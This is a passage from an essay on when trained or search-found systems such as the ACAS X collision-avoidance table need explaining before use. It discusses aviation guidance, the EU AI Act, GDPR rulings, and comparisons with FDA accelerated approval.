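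This seems to be enough for a collision warning. A pilot has a few seconds to obey a spoken instruction and couldn't use a long explanation even if one existed. The supervisors Michie and Johnston describe have time to ask questions and can overrule the machine, so an explanation is more useful to them. Investigators also have time to replay an encounter and change the assumptions one by one.

Nobody measured how much safety would be lost by limiting the system to rules people can understand. The 47% reduction is relative to TCAS, and new hand-written rules that used a better model of pilots and the delay seen in the table might have achieved part of it.

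### What aviation guidance requires

Developers of ordinary aircraft software usually follow the DO-178C standard, tracing code to written requirements and testing it against them. The program that looks up advice in the ACAS X table can go through this process like any other program. The process is harder to apply to a trained neural network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

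In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguished the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operation from those that engineers and accident investigators need. A pilot or controller may need to know why a system gave a warning and how reliable it is, while an investigator may need recorded data and a way to analyse the model. EASA also asked developers for evidence about their training data, their training process and the finished model's performance. It accepted that people may not be able to understand a model well enough, in which case developers may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by monitoring the system and switching to a backup.

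The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications based on this work. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in use, but it is a plan and adds no requirements. European and American regulators therefore expect substantial evidence and some explanation, but they have no general requirement that a trained model be completely understood before approval.

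### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. These requirements had not yet taken effect in October 2026. Developers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, keep records and monitor each system after its release. They must also document its general logic, main design choices and what it optimises. The people who use it must be able to interpret its output, and those who oversee it must be able to override or stop it.

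Under the Act, a person significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions will have a right to a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this requirement by explaining which facts about an applicant mattered, because the Act doesn't require anyone to understand how the model's weights combine them.

The Act also doesn't cover most designs found by search, because an evolved antenna or a rearranged adder isn't an AI system, even if AI designed it. Its requirements mostly don't apply directly to civil aviation equipment either, though the EU must take many of them into account when it writes future aviation rules.

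The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it wasn't clear whether an explanation under this law had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Rudin thinks such "what if" explanations are generally inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person.

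### When each rule makes sense

Proof can replace an explanation when the specification covers everything that matters. Equivalence checking gives chip makers this assurance for a circuit's logic. A complete specification is hard to write in a more open setting, and even the experienced developers of ACAS X left out parallel approaches. A proof or test based on an incomplete specification won't reveal what is missing, but a reader might notice it, as a judge could notice that Rudin's three rules ignore the current charge.

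Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* (2025) suggests that ACAS X might have prevented the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. But TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground, and this collision happened at about 300 feet. A better table could have helped only if its designers had let it give advice at that height.

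Test evidence also gets weaker when conditions change. The Go programs that lost to a weak player had excellent results against ordinary opponents. Satellite navigation lets aircraft fly closer together, so TCAS would alert too often. ACAS X's developers can put the new spacing in their model and recalculate the table, because they know the assumptions behind the old one. Someone who has only a trained network and its test scores may not know which assumptions to revisit. Monitoring helps if the first failures are small, but a collision warning system's first failure can be disastrous.

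When operators can reverse a failure, they have little reason to wait for an explanation. YouTube can fetch a file again if its cache wrongly removes it, but a prisoner can't get back years lost to a wrong risk score. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the 47% figure is right, keeping ACAS X out of aircraft until someone could explain every entry would expose passengers to nearly twice the risk of a near collision. Requiring an explanation first is not always the cautious choice, even when lives are at stake. It makes more sense when the existing design is nearly as good, or when nobody can build a convincing test.

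Using a design before explaining it, with the explanation left for later, works only if someone eventually provides one. Rudin points out that companies can profit from opacity and that the people harmed by a mistake usually bear its consequences. Operators sometimes have their own reasons to seek designs people can understand, as Google did when it wanted compiler rules that were easier to maintain. But for YouTube's cache, the engineers reported detailed measurements of the network's effect and did not report explaining its choices.

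Drug approval is a better guide to what happens to promises made before a product goes on sale. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration can allow a drug onto the market on early evidence if its maker agrees to complete further trials. In 2022, a government inspector found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, and about a third of those had missed their original completion dates. Congress then let the agency require that the trials start before approval. A regulator could similarly require a company to begin explaining a design before selling it, and let the approval expire if the company made no progress. Without a deadline, many companies would probably leave their designs unexplained as long as they made money.
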